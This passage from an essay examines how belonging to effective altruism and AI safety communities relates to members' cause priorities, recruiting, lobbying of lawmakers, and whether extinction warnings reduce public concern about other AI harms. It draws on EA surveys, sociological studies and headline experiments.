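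Some critics may not want to join the field of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about legitimate power, or about justice for people whom AI has already harmed, partly fall outside even their broad definition of AI safety. Silva and Oduro warn against absorbing research on race into the field on its existing terms.

### Remedies that serve both concerns

People who disagree about which harm matters more can often support the same precautions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability tools from safety research to audit systems for bias. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that the leading AI companies "do not know how to control their AIs", and that until somebody solves this,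 neither side will get what it wants.

Independent oversight is perhaps the easiest goal for people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction to share, since an inspector with access to a model could test it for both discrimination and help with weapons. Liability is less suited to extinction risk. Having to compensate victims gives a company a reason to prevent both biased lending and deadly accidents, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking an accident that would leave no survivors to bring one.

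People also won't necessarily use shared methods for both purposes. Silva and Oduro note that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold at which discrimination would require the company to act. NVIDIA's is an exception, covering "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sending such cases to an independent ethics committee.

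## Whether belonging changes what members prioritise

People who hold the four views disagree about why community members worry so much about AI, and part of the disagreement is factual. EAs have surveyed their own community repeatedly since 2014, so there is a good deal of evidence. The most involved members give AI a higher priority than less involved members do, but it is harder to tell whether involvement is the reason.

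### Engagement and priorities

In the 2024 EA Survey, respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. They also said how they would divide EA's resources between broad groups of causes, and their answers varied with how engaged they were.

| Average share of resources | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 38.9% | 29.7% |
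| Near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Engagement was the strongest predictor in Ballan's summary, but even less engaged members gave almost 30 per cent to longtermist causes. The public would probably give much less, judging by how low extinction ranked in Seismic's survey. Much of the difference between EAs and other people therefore seems to exist before people become heavily involved. Either EA attracts people with unusual priorities, or a little exposure to it changes their priorities substantially.

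Respondents rated their own engagement, again on a five-point scale. *EA Survey 2019*, by Rethink Priorities, which analyses the surveys, gives the scale's wording. People with "mild" engagement have, for example, read a few articles or spent about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website. Those with "considerable" engagement might have attended a conference, applied for careers coaching or organised a meetup, and those with "high" engagement might help to lead a local group or work at an EA organisation. In 2024 the researchers counted the top two levels as high engagement and the other three as low.

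This scale measures both commitment and involvement in EA organisations and events. A surgeon who gives a fifth of her salary to malaria charities but never goes to a conference may rate herself in the middle, while a junior employee of an AI safety nonprofit rates himself at the top. One reader of the 2022 results complained that people who favour global health often donate or work outside EA organisations, so they look less engaged even when they are just as committed. If EA organisations offer more jobs in AI than in malaria, some of the correlation comes from the job market.

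To separate engagement from traits such as age, the researchers used multiple linear regression. For each cause, they fitted an equation of this form:

rating = a + b₁ × engagement + b₂ × age + b₃ × year of joining + b₄ × man + b₅ × white + b₆ × student

Engagement is 1 for a highly engaged person and 0 for anyone else, and the last three terms work the same way. A computer chooses the values of a and the b's that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones. b₁ is the difference in predicted rating between a highly engaged person and a less engaged person who matches them in the other five respects. It was positive for AI and negative for climate change and global health. The researchers also tried a random forest, a more flexible method that can detect curved relationships, but it predicted people's answers no better.

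The model can only control for things the researchers asked about, and it does not include what people thought when they joined. Even the strongest predictor may be fairly weak. In 2019, Rethink Priorities found that similar models, which included membership of groups such as LessWrong, explained only 2 to 15 per cent of the variation in priorities.

Beliefs were a better predictor of members' priorities. In 2022, survey respondents rated how far they agreed with four statements: that the very long-term future is the most important consideration, that they were comfortable supporting work with a low probability of a high impact, that they were roughly neutral about risk, and that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds. Their average agreement accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in how far they favoured longtermist causes over near-term ones. This gives some support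 to members who say that arguments drive their priorities. But highly engaged people also agreed with the statements more, so newcomers could be picking up both the beliefs and the priorities from the community.

### Two histories with the same result

Suppose 1,000 people join a movement and a researcher surveys them five years later. Of the 260 who are now highly engaged, 120 (46 per cent) prioritise AI risk, compared with 180 (24 per cent) of the other 740. This gap could have arisen in two quite different ways.

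In the first case, nobody changes their mind, and selection explains the whole difference in priorities between highly engaged members and the rest. Of 1,000 people who join, 300 already favour AI. Because they like what they find, 40 per cent of them become highly engaged, compared with 20 per cent of the other 700.

In the second case, only 243 people prioritise AI risk at the start, and they are no more likely than anyone else to get involved. By chance, 63 of them are among the 260 people who become highly engaged. The other 197 engaged members then spend their evenings with people who worry about AI, and 57 of the 197 come to prioritise AI risk through socialisation.

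| | Selection | Socialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who favour AI | 300 of 1,000 | 243 of 1,000 |
| People who become highly engaged | 260 | 260 |
| Those among the 260 who favoured AI on joining | 120 | 63 |
| Those among the 260 who switch to AI | 0 | 57 |
| **Highly engaged members who favour AI five years later** | **120 of 260** | **120 of 260** |
| **Other members who favour AI five years later** | **180 of 740** | **180 of 740** |

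The researcher sees only the last two rows, which are the same in both histories, so a regression would give engagement the same coefficient, 22 percentage points, in each. A bigger survey wouldn't help, because 100,000 newcomers could divide in the same proportions. To tell the histories apart, the researcher has to find out what the 260 thought when they joined.

Both processes could also operate together, and some of the 57 who switch may simply have heard a good argument.

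### Members who changed their minds

In a 2019 survey, 42 per cent of 1,944 effective altruists said they had prioritised a different cause when they first got involved. Rethink Priorities reported that 57 per cent of those who had changed started with global poverty. When they had to choose one broad cause, 54 per cent of them chose the long-term future and existential risk.

Most changes were towards the long-term future. Of the respondents who chose that cause, 55 per cent had changed cause since joining, compared with 16 per cent of those who chose global poverty. If members remember correctly, selection alone cannot explain their priorities, because most of those who put the long-term future first had a different priority when they joined.

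Respondents may misremember what they cared about several years ago, especially if they now find it embarrassing. The long-term future category is also wider than AI, and nearly half of the people who rated climate change a top priority chose that category when they could pick only one broad cause. The survey also missed anyone who had changed their mind and left.

Highly engaged people were more likely to have changed cause, as one would expect if socialisation shapes priorities. But those who had changed had been in EA for an average of 3.6 years, compared with 3.2 for those who had not. If the community gradually weakened its members' other commitments, one might expect a larger gap. Perhaps most people who switch do so early, or close involvement matters more than time in the community.

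People's priorities also vary with how they came to EA. After allowing for other factors, Rethink Priorities found that people who got involved through The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to poverty charities, were 16 percentage points more likely to choose global poverty. Members of LessWrong were about 20 points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future, and people who had received 80,000 Hours coaching were 15 points more likely. The result for The Life You Can Save looks like selection, since people who find EA through a poverty charity presumably cared about poverty already. The coaching result is harder to interpret because the advisers may have persuaded people, but people who already worried about AI also had more reason to apply to an organisation that ranked it first.

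Moss and Schmiess found that support for longtermist causes was again higher among more engaged respondents in the 2020 survey, and the same was true in 2022. The share of highly engaged respondents rose from 44 per cent in 2019 to 55 per cent in 2022, which would have raised average support for AI as a cause even if no individual had changed their views. This shift can't fully explain the increase, though, because support rose among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents.

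### Friends and departures

About half of the respondents in 2019 knew at most two EAs well enough to ask for a personal favour. Among people at the top level of engagement, 61 per cent knew more than ten that well, compared with 14 per cent one level down and below 2 per cent at every lower level. Highly engaged people therefore nearly always have at least some friends in the movement, and usually have many. This makes the engagement scale a better measure of belonging than its wording suggests, but it also makes it very hard to separate the influence of friends from that of an EA job or a lot of reading.

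When respondents named up to three things that were important for keeping them in EA, 43 per cent chose personal contacts and 27 per cent chose a local group. Only the blog Slate Star Codex came close to local groups, at 21 per cent. Personal contacts help to keep people in the movement, so they have more time to influence members' priorities, but these figures don't show whether they do.

Enough people leave effective altruism that departures could shift its priorities. Hurford's *How long do EAs stay* estimated from survey data that roughly 60 per cent of EAs are still around after four or five years. Matching email addresses gave only about 16 per cent, which is probably too low because people change their addresses. If 300 of 1,000 newcomers favour AI, and 80 per cent of them stay for five years but only half of the others do, then 240 of the 590 who remain favour AI. AI's share rises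 from 30 to 41 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

People who favour other causes may leave EA more often, and some do grow unhappy with it. In the 2019 survey, about 12 per cent of those who explained why their interest in EA had fallen over the previous year mentioned causes, often complaining that a single cause had come to dominate. About 18 per cent said they were too busy. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) covers 398 people who answered a smaller survey in the winter of 2023–24. Of the 304 who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22 per cent named the way EA prioritises causes as a very important one, and 16 per cent, largely the same people, named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism.

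In the same survey, 39 per cent of respondents had become less engaged over the previous year and 29 per cent more engaged. That was the year after the collapse of FTX, and respondents complained about leadership and scandals nearly as often as about causes. Almost a third had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas.

The 2024 survey gives some evidence that disagreement over AI does not drive people out. People who gave AI a high priority were more satisfied with the community, and those who gave global poverty the highest rating were less satisfied than those who gave it a middling one. Yet people's expectations of still being involved in three years hardly varied with their ratings of either cause. Members who disliked the emphasis on AI were apparently dissatisfied but staying. However, the survey could not reach people who had already left, and some who expected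 to stay may still leave.

One thesis examines "value drift", members' term for losing the values that brought them to EA. Its author, who worked for an organisation that promotes EA, interviewed 18 people. Fifteen said they had not drifted significantly, and fifteen mentioned losing touch with the community as a reason they or others might leave. One interviewee had moved away from a city with many EAs and found that "different parts of me took over". After moving back and hearing what others were working on, this person felt they were doing nothing good with their life and returned to the movement. Another said their work sometimes had little to do with animals any more and was "all for some sort of social pressure".

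Others thought being around other members made little difference. One interviewee had tried to live by EA's ideas before knowing the movement existed, and expected to do the same "on a desert island". Most of the interviewees came from EA Facebook groups, and nearly all were still heavily involved, so the thesis provides little evidence about people who had really left. It does show that members seldom call a shift in focus from poverty to AI "value drift", but do use the term for a member who starts giving to a local school instead. One interviewee pointed out that someone who went on caring about malaria while the community moved towards AI might look like the one who had changed.

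### What members believe about each other

People who want to fit in have to guess what others in the group think. In a 2024 survey, AE Studio asked roughly 250 EAs how promising they found various causes and how promising they thought the community found them. On a five-point scale, respondents gave AI risk an average of 3.84 but predicted a community average of 4.43. About 25 per cent agreed that longtermist causes should be EA's primary focus, but respondents predicted that more than 40 per cent would.

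Taken at face value, this means members think their community is keener on AI than it is. Social psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance. For example, a student organiser who privately thinks malaria matters most might book a speaker on AI because she assumes her members expect it. The members, several of whom also prioritise malaria, then see another talk on AI and conclude that everybody else cares about it. AI could remain the group's priority even if few members privately thought it should be. Deference would make the problem worse, because newcomers would be trusting a judgement that many members had never made.

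However, the same numbers are evidence that members don't simply conform. Many of these respondents told AE Studio that they preferred something other than AI, even though they believed that the people around them strongly favoured it. If the community puts pressure on its members, these respondents resisted it, at least in an anonymous survey.

AE Studio noticed that funding matched members' predictions of each other's views better than their actual views. It suggested that large funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than the average member did, and that members' predictions reflected this. This is plausible because grants, jobs and conference programmes are easy to see, while most members never hear what most others privately think.

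David Moss, one of the Rethink Priorities researchers behind the EA Survey, disputed AE Studio's account of what members believe. He argued that his own surveys had reached more of the highly engaged members, and he objected to AE Studio's use of the word "promising". A respondent can call every cause promising, but has to choose between causes when dividing up resources. The word may also suggest something young and undeveloped, so a person might call a small field promising and still want a larger one to get most of the money.

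Moss also thought AE Studio was wrong to describe members as lukewarm. In his data, answers to a question about longtermism had two peaks, one among people who tended to agree and one among people who tended to disagree, so the average described few members. People who reject longtermism as EA's "primary focus" also don't necessarily reject longtermist causes, since they may think EA shouldn't have a primary focus. AE Studio answered that its own results had a single peak, and that the two teams had asked different people different questions. Both sides agreed that a sizeable minority thought EA had moved too far towards AI and existential risk.

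The design of the survey probably explains part of the gap. AE Studio surveyed technical alignment researchers separately from other EAs, but it asked the other EAs to predict the views of "the EA community as a whole", which includes many people who work on AI. Accurate predictions would therefore have shown more enthusiasm for AI than AE Studio found among the respondents themselves. In the 2022 EA Survey, 46 per cent of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. AE Studio's survey used a different statement, but its respondents predicted a similar figure.

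The roughly 125 alignment researchers who took AE Studio's other survey also misjudged their colleagues' timelines. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues did, though they accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues favoured. If researchers choose projects to suit the timeline they think everyone else accepts, a mistake like this could affect their work without changing anyone's private opinion.

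### Joining before believing

The sociologist Ziad Munson found a clearer case of belonging before belief among American activists against abortion, 82 of whom gave him their life histories. *The Accidental Activists*, Shields's review of Munson's book, reports that only 13 per cent were "self starters" whose convictions had led them to contact an organisation. About half had been ambivalent about abortion or had supported legal abortion before they took part. One woman first went to a legislative hearing because a doctor she trusted had urged her to.

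In Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, Munson explains that many activists first attended a rally with friends, relatives or roommates, without really knowing what it was about. They developed strong beliefs later, by taking part. According to Climate Advocacy Lab, 23 per cent of the activists supported abortion rights at the time of their first event and 20 per cent were undecided. Activists were more likely than others to have been at a turning point in their lives when they got involved. A fifth of them found their faith as they joined the movement or afterwards.

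Similarly, many people meet EA at university, which is a turning point for almost anyone, and often through a friend or a student group. In a survey from the winter of 2023–24, most EAs said that the movement's philosophical ideas had mattered more in drawing them in than its particular causes. Munson's work is a reason to treat such answers with some caution. The activists he studied also gave high-minded explanations, and he learned about the roommates and the doctor only by taking them through their lives step by step. Nobody seems to have interviewed a large group of AI safety researchers in this way.

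Munson also argues that belief alone can't explain activism. Lehigh University quotes him as saying that tens of millions of Americans are devout and conservative, but only a very small fraction of them ever protest against abortion. Similarly, most Americans in the *Politico* poll saw AI as a danger to humanity, but very few people work on AI safety. Social ties may do more to determine which worried people act than who is worried.

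The comparison is limited because many of Munson's activists moved from indifference or opposition to firm belief, while an EA who moves from malaria to AI still wants to do as much good as possible and has changed their mind about how. That is a smaller step, and an argument could more easily bring it about. Munson's life histories also come from people who became activists, so they can't show how many others went to a rally with a roommate, disliked it and never returned. Without that number, it is impossible to say how often going along with others leads to belief.

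### What a panel could settle

*Have EA priorities changed over time* compares the answers of 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 EA surveys, matched by scrambled email addresses. It also compares the preferences of people who joined in different years, and the two methods gave similar results. But anyone who answered in 2015 had already found the movement, and may already have had friends in it, so their answers can't show what they thought when they arrived.

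A better panel would start earlier. Organisers could ask people to rank causes when they sign up for an introductory course, and researchers could then survey them every year, including those who leave. In the invented example, this would give the answer almost at once, because either 120 or 63 of the 260 highly engaged members would have favoured AI from the start. It would also show whether people raised their rating of AI before or after they made friends in the movement. If most did so before, those friendships would be an unlikely cause of the change.

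Keeping people in the panel would be difficult. If it lost members at the rate the matched email addresses suggest, about 160 of the 1,000 newcomers would remain after four or five years, including perhaps nine of the 57 who switched. Researchers would have to track down people who had lost interest, which is expensive. In a reply to a reader of Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, the survey team said it had failed to find funding even for more analysis of the community's growth.

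A panel survey would not show why people changed their priorities, because someone persuaded by a book and someone who wanted to please a housemate could give the same answers every year. An experiment lasting a few months might help. A course with more good applicants than places could fill its last places by lottery, and researchers could compare the winners with the losers a year later. They could also give all the students the same reading list, with half working through it alone and half also meeting for a weekly dinner. If both groups came to care about AI equally, the reading would probably be the cause. If only the dinner group did, the company must have mattered, although some of them might just have understood the arguments better after discussing them.

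## Whether belonging displaces practical action

A weekly dinner might persuade someone to worry about AI without leading them to do anything about it. Some critics, including a few inside the community, think this is common. They argue that friends praise a member for running a retreat, writing a clever post or bringing in a promising student, whether or not any of it makes a catastrophe less likely, and that members who want that praise will gradually shift their effort towards whatever earns it.

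Suppose a member has one free evening a week. She can host a discussion group or help write responses to government consultations on AI. Twelve people thank her for the discussion, while the civil servants never write back. If she thinks the consultations would do more good but keeps hosting anyway, belonging has displaced practical action. If she honestly thinks the discussions do more good, she may be wrong, but belonging isn't the reason for her choice.

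If belonging displaces practical action, then among people who agree on what is useful, we would expect those with more friends in the community to spend more of their time on whatever those friends admire. We would also expect enjoyable projects to continue despite evidence that they achieve nothing.

AI safety is especially prone to this problem because nobody can observe a prevented catastrophe, so even researchers who care only about results have to rely heavily on their colleagues' opinions. One of Reardon's readers feared that people who leave EA offices would start to seek the respect of new colleagues. That would be a loss only if their old colleagues respected useful work.

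### Talking and living like a member

Student anthropologist Dan Artus studied daily life in the London effective altruism (EA) group for his dissertation, which Griffes (2019) shared on the EA Forum as *Radical Consequence and Heretical Knots*. The members he describes don't seem to prefer talking to acting. One of them, Claire, relied on charity evaluators because they had done more research than she ever could, a practice that can cut discussion short. She said members often watched factory farming videos when they needed motivation. Another member called donating to an ineffective local charity a guilty pleasure, like buying an ice cream.

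One reader took the "heretical knot" of the title to mean that members could always do more good, so they keep second-guessing themselves and burn out. Burnout also reduces what people achieve, but on this reading it comes from pressure to do too much.

Artus also describes "Sarah", a volunteer who complained of elitism and later left. She saw the future the group offered her as incompatible with the kind of effective person she wanted to be. One reader doubted how much of the London group Artus had captured but still recognised the pattern, and thought some people accept EA's logic but can't see themselves as the high-earning hero of the story. In Sarah's case, the shared identity did lose the group some practical help by putting off a volunteer.

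Joanna Wiaterek's undergraduate dissertation *Being an EA*, written between August 2022 and May 2023, analyses EA as a lifestyle movement. People in such movements pursue social change through everyday choices, such as what they eat, and come to see those choices as part of who they are. Living correctly can then start to feel like success. Giving away a tenth of one's income is a way of life that also pays for malaria nets, but nobody can make AI safer by living in a particular way. Someone who goes vegan, reads the right blogs and attends the conferences might feel fully involved in preventing extinction without having done any work on it.

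Neither dissertation shows how often that happens. Wiaterek worked from a few examples and drew no conclusions about EA as a whole. Both dissertations cover the EA movement in general rather than people who work on AI. Sarah Paust, a doctoral student in anthropology, is now studying how people become effective altruists, and her research may provide better evidence.

### Recruiting people who recruit others

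A student group that only recruited next year's members would be a clear case of goal displacement, but there is a serious argument for recruiting. Asya Bergal (2026) argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that someone who spends a little time drawing an equally talented friend into the field can almost double their lifetime impact. Bergal works on a Coefficient Giving team that gave more than $150 million to recruiting, training and similar work in 2025, and so has both a stake in the argument and unusual access to evidence.

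The argument works only if enough recruits go on to do something other than recruit. For example, 100 recruiters might each bring in two people. Some of these newcomers take up direct work, such as research or policy. The others each recruit two more people, and the same share of this second group takes up direct work before time runs out.

| Share of newcomers who take up direct work | Newcomers | Direct workers among them |
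|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 200 |
| 75% | 300 | 225 |
| 25% | 500 | 125 |

Some recruiting of recruiters helps, because it results in 225 direct workers rather than 200. But the movement with the most newcomers has the fewest direct workers, so judging the three movements by size would mean choosing the worst one.

The early stages of recruitment appear to have outgrown the later ones. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time workers, while *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish the field's research programmes in 2026. If each fellow finished only one programme and wanted a full-time job in the field, the field would have to roughly triple within a year to employ them all. Far more people are turned away, as many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. However, fellows do research during their fellowships,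 and a young field may need a surplus of trainees to grow.

Some insiders dislike the pressure to join. A reader of Bergal's post had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pushed towards AI regardless of their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Another reader replied that many capable people hold back because they underestimate themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed with Bergal that the field does too little recruiting and training, but wanted people who do direct work to take on more of both. That would be a useful safeguard, because a recruiter who is also a researcher knows what newcomers will face and gives up research time to recruit them.

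### What the Centre for Effective Altruism counts

The Centre for Effective Altruism once described its recruits as moving down a funnel, and it still measures its work in tiers. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (February 2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that every tier they tracked had grown by 20 to 25 per cent, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent.

| Tier | Example of what qualifies someone | 2024 | 2025 |
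|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Clicking a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively involved | Finishing an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | Attending an EA Global conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Actualizing impact | Holding a "high-impact" job after using the Centre's programmes | 2,250 | 2,700 |

The top three rows measure participation. The bottom row is closer to a result, but it counts people in high-impact jobs whatever they achieve there. To qualify, a person must have used one of the Centre's programmes in the previous three years and hold a suitable job, which staff check on LinkedIn. About 30 per cent of the growth came from people who already had such jobs when they first dealt with the Centre. The Centre could therefore raise this number without changing anybody's career, by getting established safety researchers to click on its newsletter.

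The Centre's staff call the number a proxy, do not claim that their programmes caused the career changes, and say they are not yet modelling what would have happened without the programmes. The number also leaves out donations, so it misses some real results. The staff plan to set more ambitious goals from 2027, focused on the number of people who make significant contributions, because earlier tiers represent only potential impact.

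Good intentions don't rule out goal displacement, since the leaders Michels studied also still professed their party's aims. A better test would be whether the Centre closed a popular programme after learning that it changed no careers. These figures show little sign that discussion is displacing practical work, at least online. The number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by only 1 per cent in 2025, after two years of decline, and the Centre more than halved the staff time it spent on the site.

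### Work that peers admire

Bergal wrote the post partly because people in the community seemed much less excited about recruiting than funders were. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* similarly complains that most people with the right skills prefer more direct roles. If both are right, wanting to impress other members would draw people away from recruiting and towards research. Critics can still argue that money supports too much recruiting and prestige supports too much fashionable research, but these problems have different causes and would need different remedies.

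The enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability is the best-known example of a fashion in research. One commenter on Bergal's post went further and called most current alignment work useless, but added that the same is true of most work in any field. The commenter thought safety workers do most of their good by helping other people understand what is happening with AI. If that is correct, the community admires the wrong work. However, an insider's low opinion of the research can't show that members chose it for the admiration, because they may have misjudged what works.

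### Plain warnings to lawmakers

The most direct accusation comes from Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), he argues that for a decade insiders have kept finding clever reasons not to tell politicians plainly that AI could cause human extinction. The "spectre" is a habit of preferring projects that "avoid alienating friends in a community that is intertwined with AI companies". Each project is defensible on its own, but almost none involves telling politicians plainly about the risk of extinction.

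ControlAI, by contrast, contacted British lawmakers without introductions, told them about the risk of extinction from AI and asked them to support binding regulation. Experts had warned that politicians weren't ready to hear this. By February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. Alfour concludes that the experts were wrong and that politicians mostly lacked information.

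A commenter on LessWrong was unimpressed because only about 35 of the supporters were among the 650 members of the House of Commons, and 33 MPs had signed a motion on the dangers of chatbots that same month. The commenter looked up five supporters and found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. In his speech, Lake discussed experiments by Apollo Research, the kind of organisation Alfour thinks has avoided the subject.

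ControlAI (2026) gives a fuller record, which should be read with the same care as the Centre's. By March the group, with fewer than 15 staff for most of the period, had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries. Two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament are better evidence than the number of briefings that lawmakers listened. One supporter had also proposed an amendment on superintelligence to a British cybersecurity bill, but Parliament had not yet debated it. This record refutes the prediction that lawmakers would refuse to listen, though it can't show that briefings do more good than research.

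It is also hard to tell whether friendship explains the earlier caution. Alfour says ControlAI itself began with short campaigns, including one against deepfakes, to get its funding started, which suggests that money mattered too. Others have strategic reasons for caution. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, opposes creating a popular constituency for AI safety at all. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a poll in which 89 per cent of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, so a lobbyist might sensibly raise the regulator first. Alfour suggests that readers whose first instinct is to object should ask themselves why. That may be good advice, but it also makes disagreement look like a sign of social loyalty.

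Many insiders have chosen less public kinds of action. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which advocates take jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. An advocate who does this well may change a company's testing rules without speaking publicly. But speaking out could offend their colleagues or lose them their salary, so they may be staying silent out of fear rather than tact.

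By September 2026, more people were speaking out. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the labs increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, and an advocate at Public Citizen said that multiple AI insiders had now warned lawmakers, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. These warnings count against the idea that loyalty to employers keeps everyone quiet. Speaking out had also become easier, because several company leaders were themselves calling for slower development.

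### Groups that turned inward

The most extreme cases are a few small groups at the edge of the rationalist community. Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have harmed nobody. The most notorious, nicknamed the Zizians, is linked to six violent deaths. Brennan, who is a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with such groups and considers the wider community "remarkably functional". Half a dozen groups are too few, in a movement of thousands, to show how ordinary members spend their time.

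Brennan's comparison between these groups is more useful. At Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, the teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal. Those that spent many hours examining each other's minds did worse, and some researchers came to believe in demons. A former resident of Benton House, an early rationalist group house, remembered learning to drive and getting a first programming job there. The residents of Benton House were also close and believed they were helping to save the world, so closeness alone can't explain the difference. Outside tasks that people could visibly fail at seem to have protected the groups that did better.

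The causation may also run the other way, with a lack of practical work leading people to turn to an inward-looking group. Brennan suggests that many people have these tense conversations because they think AI is terribly important and can't find any way to help.

### Friends who get people to act

The best evidence that belonging promotes action comes from the American civil rights movement. In the summer of 1964, more than 1,000 volunteers, mostly white students from the North, went to Mississippi to register voters and run schools. Publishers Weekly's *Freedom Summer* recounts that local segregationists murdered three participants within ten days, and that dozens more faced beatings and arrest.

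In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the application forms of 720 people who went to Mississippi with those of 241 who applied but withdrew. The participants belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. In a passage from his later book, reproduced in the blog post *Activism and social linkages*, McAdam writes that the participants "were not appreciably more committed" than those who withdrew. Almost everyone in the study wanted to go, but those with friends on the project were more likely to do so.

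In Mississippi, belonging seems to have helped people do work that might have killed them. This is close to the reverse of the displacement critics fear, in which belonging gives people the satisfaction of a cause without the work. McAdam also found that the volunteers who were still active decades later had kept closer ties to other activists.

McAdam couldn't assign friends at random, so some of the pattern may exist because energetic activists make activist friends. The kind of tie also matters. His volunteers knew other people who were going to Mississippi, and a person who stayed at home would have had to explain why. A student whose friends are all applying for jobs in AI policy is in a similar position. If those friends all wrote posts about AI policy instead, the student might feel just as much pressure, but to write posts rather than apply for jobs.

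Some careers in AI safety do follow McAdam's pattern. Adam Kaufman told Bergal that he joined a reading group at Harvard, found the people extremely cool and made most of his close friends there. Through the group he met the head of Redwood Research, where he now works. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. Friends from the Cambridge EA group and a call with 80,000 Hours helped him take AI safety seriously as a career, and he is now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. He describes one of his early internships as "kind of useless" for its direct impact, and an observer that summer would have seen him achieving little while enjoying the company of clever friends.

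Marius Hobbhahn said the people he looked up to nudged him towards AI safety. He also said Apollo, the organisation behind the experiments in Lake's speech, "definitely wouldn't exist" without the mentoring programme MATS.

Bergal chose these stories as successes. Of the nine people she quotes, four do or lead technical research, two give out grants, and three mainly recruit, train or communicate. Her team's broader 2023 survey covered 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of these, 60 per cent listed a programme or organisation that the team funded among their four most important influences, and a quarter listed a university group. Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through those same organisations and that respondents knew her team was running the survey. The survey also missed people who joined a university group, enjoyed it and did nothing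 further, and its respondents included some professional recruiters.

The field's growth is stronger evidence that belonging hasn't displaced practical action. According to 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017. The workforce is now far larger. Its members have built organisations that test AI systems, and some have taken jobs in government. People who only wanted company could have found it with much less effort. But this growth doesn't show that AI is any safer, and neither side in this argument has a good measure of that.

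### Measures that could decide

McAdam's method would transfer easily because training programmes and employers know who accepted a place and then withdrew. Researchers could ask both those who took up their places and those who withdrew how many people they knew in the field and how those people spent their time. If ties to people in direct work predict taking up a place but ties to people who mainly discuss AI do not, both McAdam and the critics are partly right.

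To test the effect of admiration, researchers could ask members to rate a list of projects twice, once for usefulness and once for how much their friends would respect someone who worked on them. They could use time diaries to see which rating better predicts how people spend their time. Members with many friends in the community should be more influenced by the second rating if the displacement claim is true.

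Experiments could test more directly whether belonging displaces practical action. Han (2016), in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*, used field experiments to study how organisations foster activism by building relationships. An AI campaign could similarly give all its volunteers the same instructions and invite a random half to meet every week. If the half who meet contact more lawmakers than the rest, that would suggest belonging helps, but if they mostly organise more meetings, that would support the critics.

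Plain advocacy can be tested too. A group like ControlAI can't brief every lawmaker at once, so it could draw lots to decide whom to brief first. A year later, researchers could compare the speeches, amendments and votes of lawmakers it had briefed with those of lawmakers still waiting for a briefing. Lawmakers talk to each other, which would blur the comparison, but a large effect should still be visible.

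## Whether warnings of extinction reduce public concern about other harms

ControlAI, PauseAI and similar groups want many more people to hear that AI could cause human extinction. If the distraction argument is right, people who hear this will care less about harms such as biased hiring software or faked videos. This part of the argument is unusually easy to test, because researchers can run experiments with members of the public.

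### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three such experiments. They ran them in 2024 with 10,800 people from the survey site Prolific, none of whom took part more than once. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

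Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

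Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a particular problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

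The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
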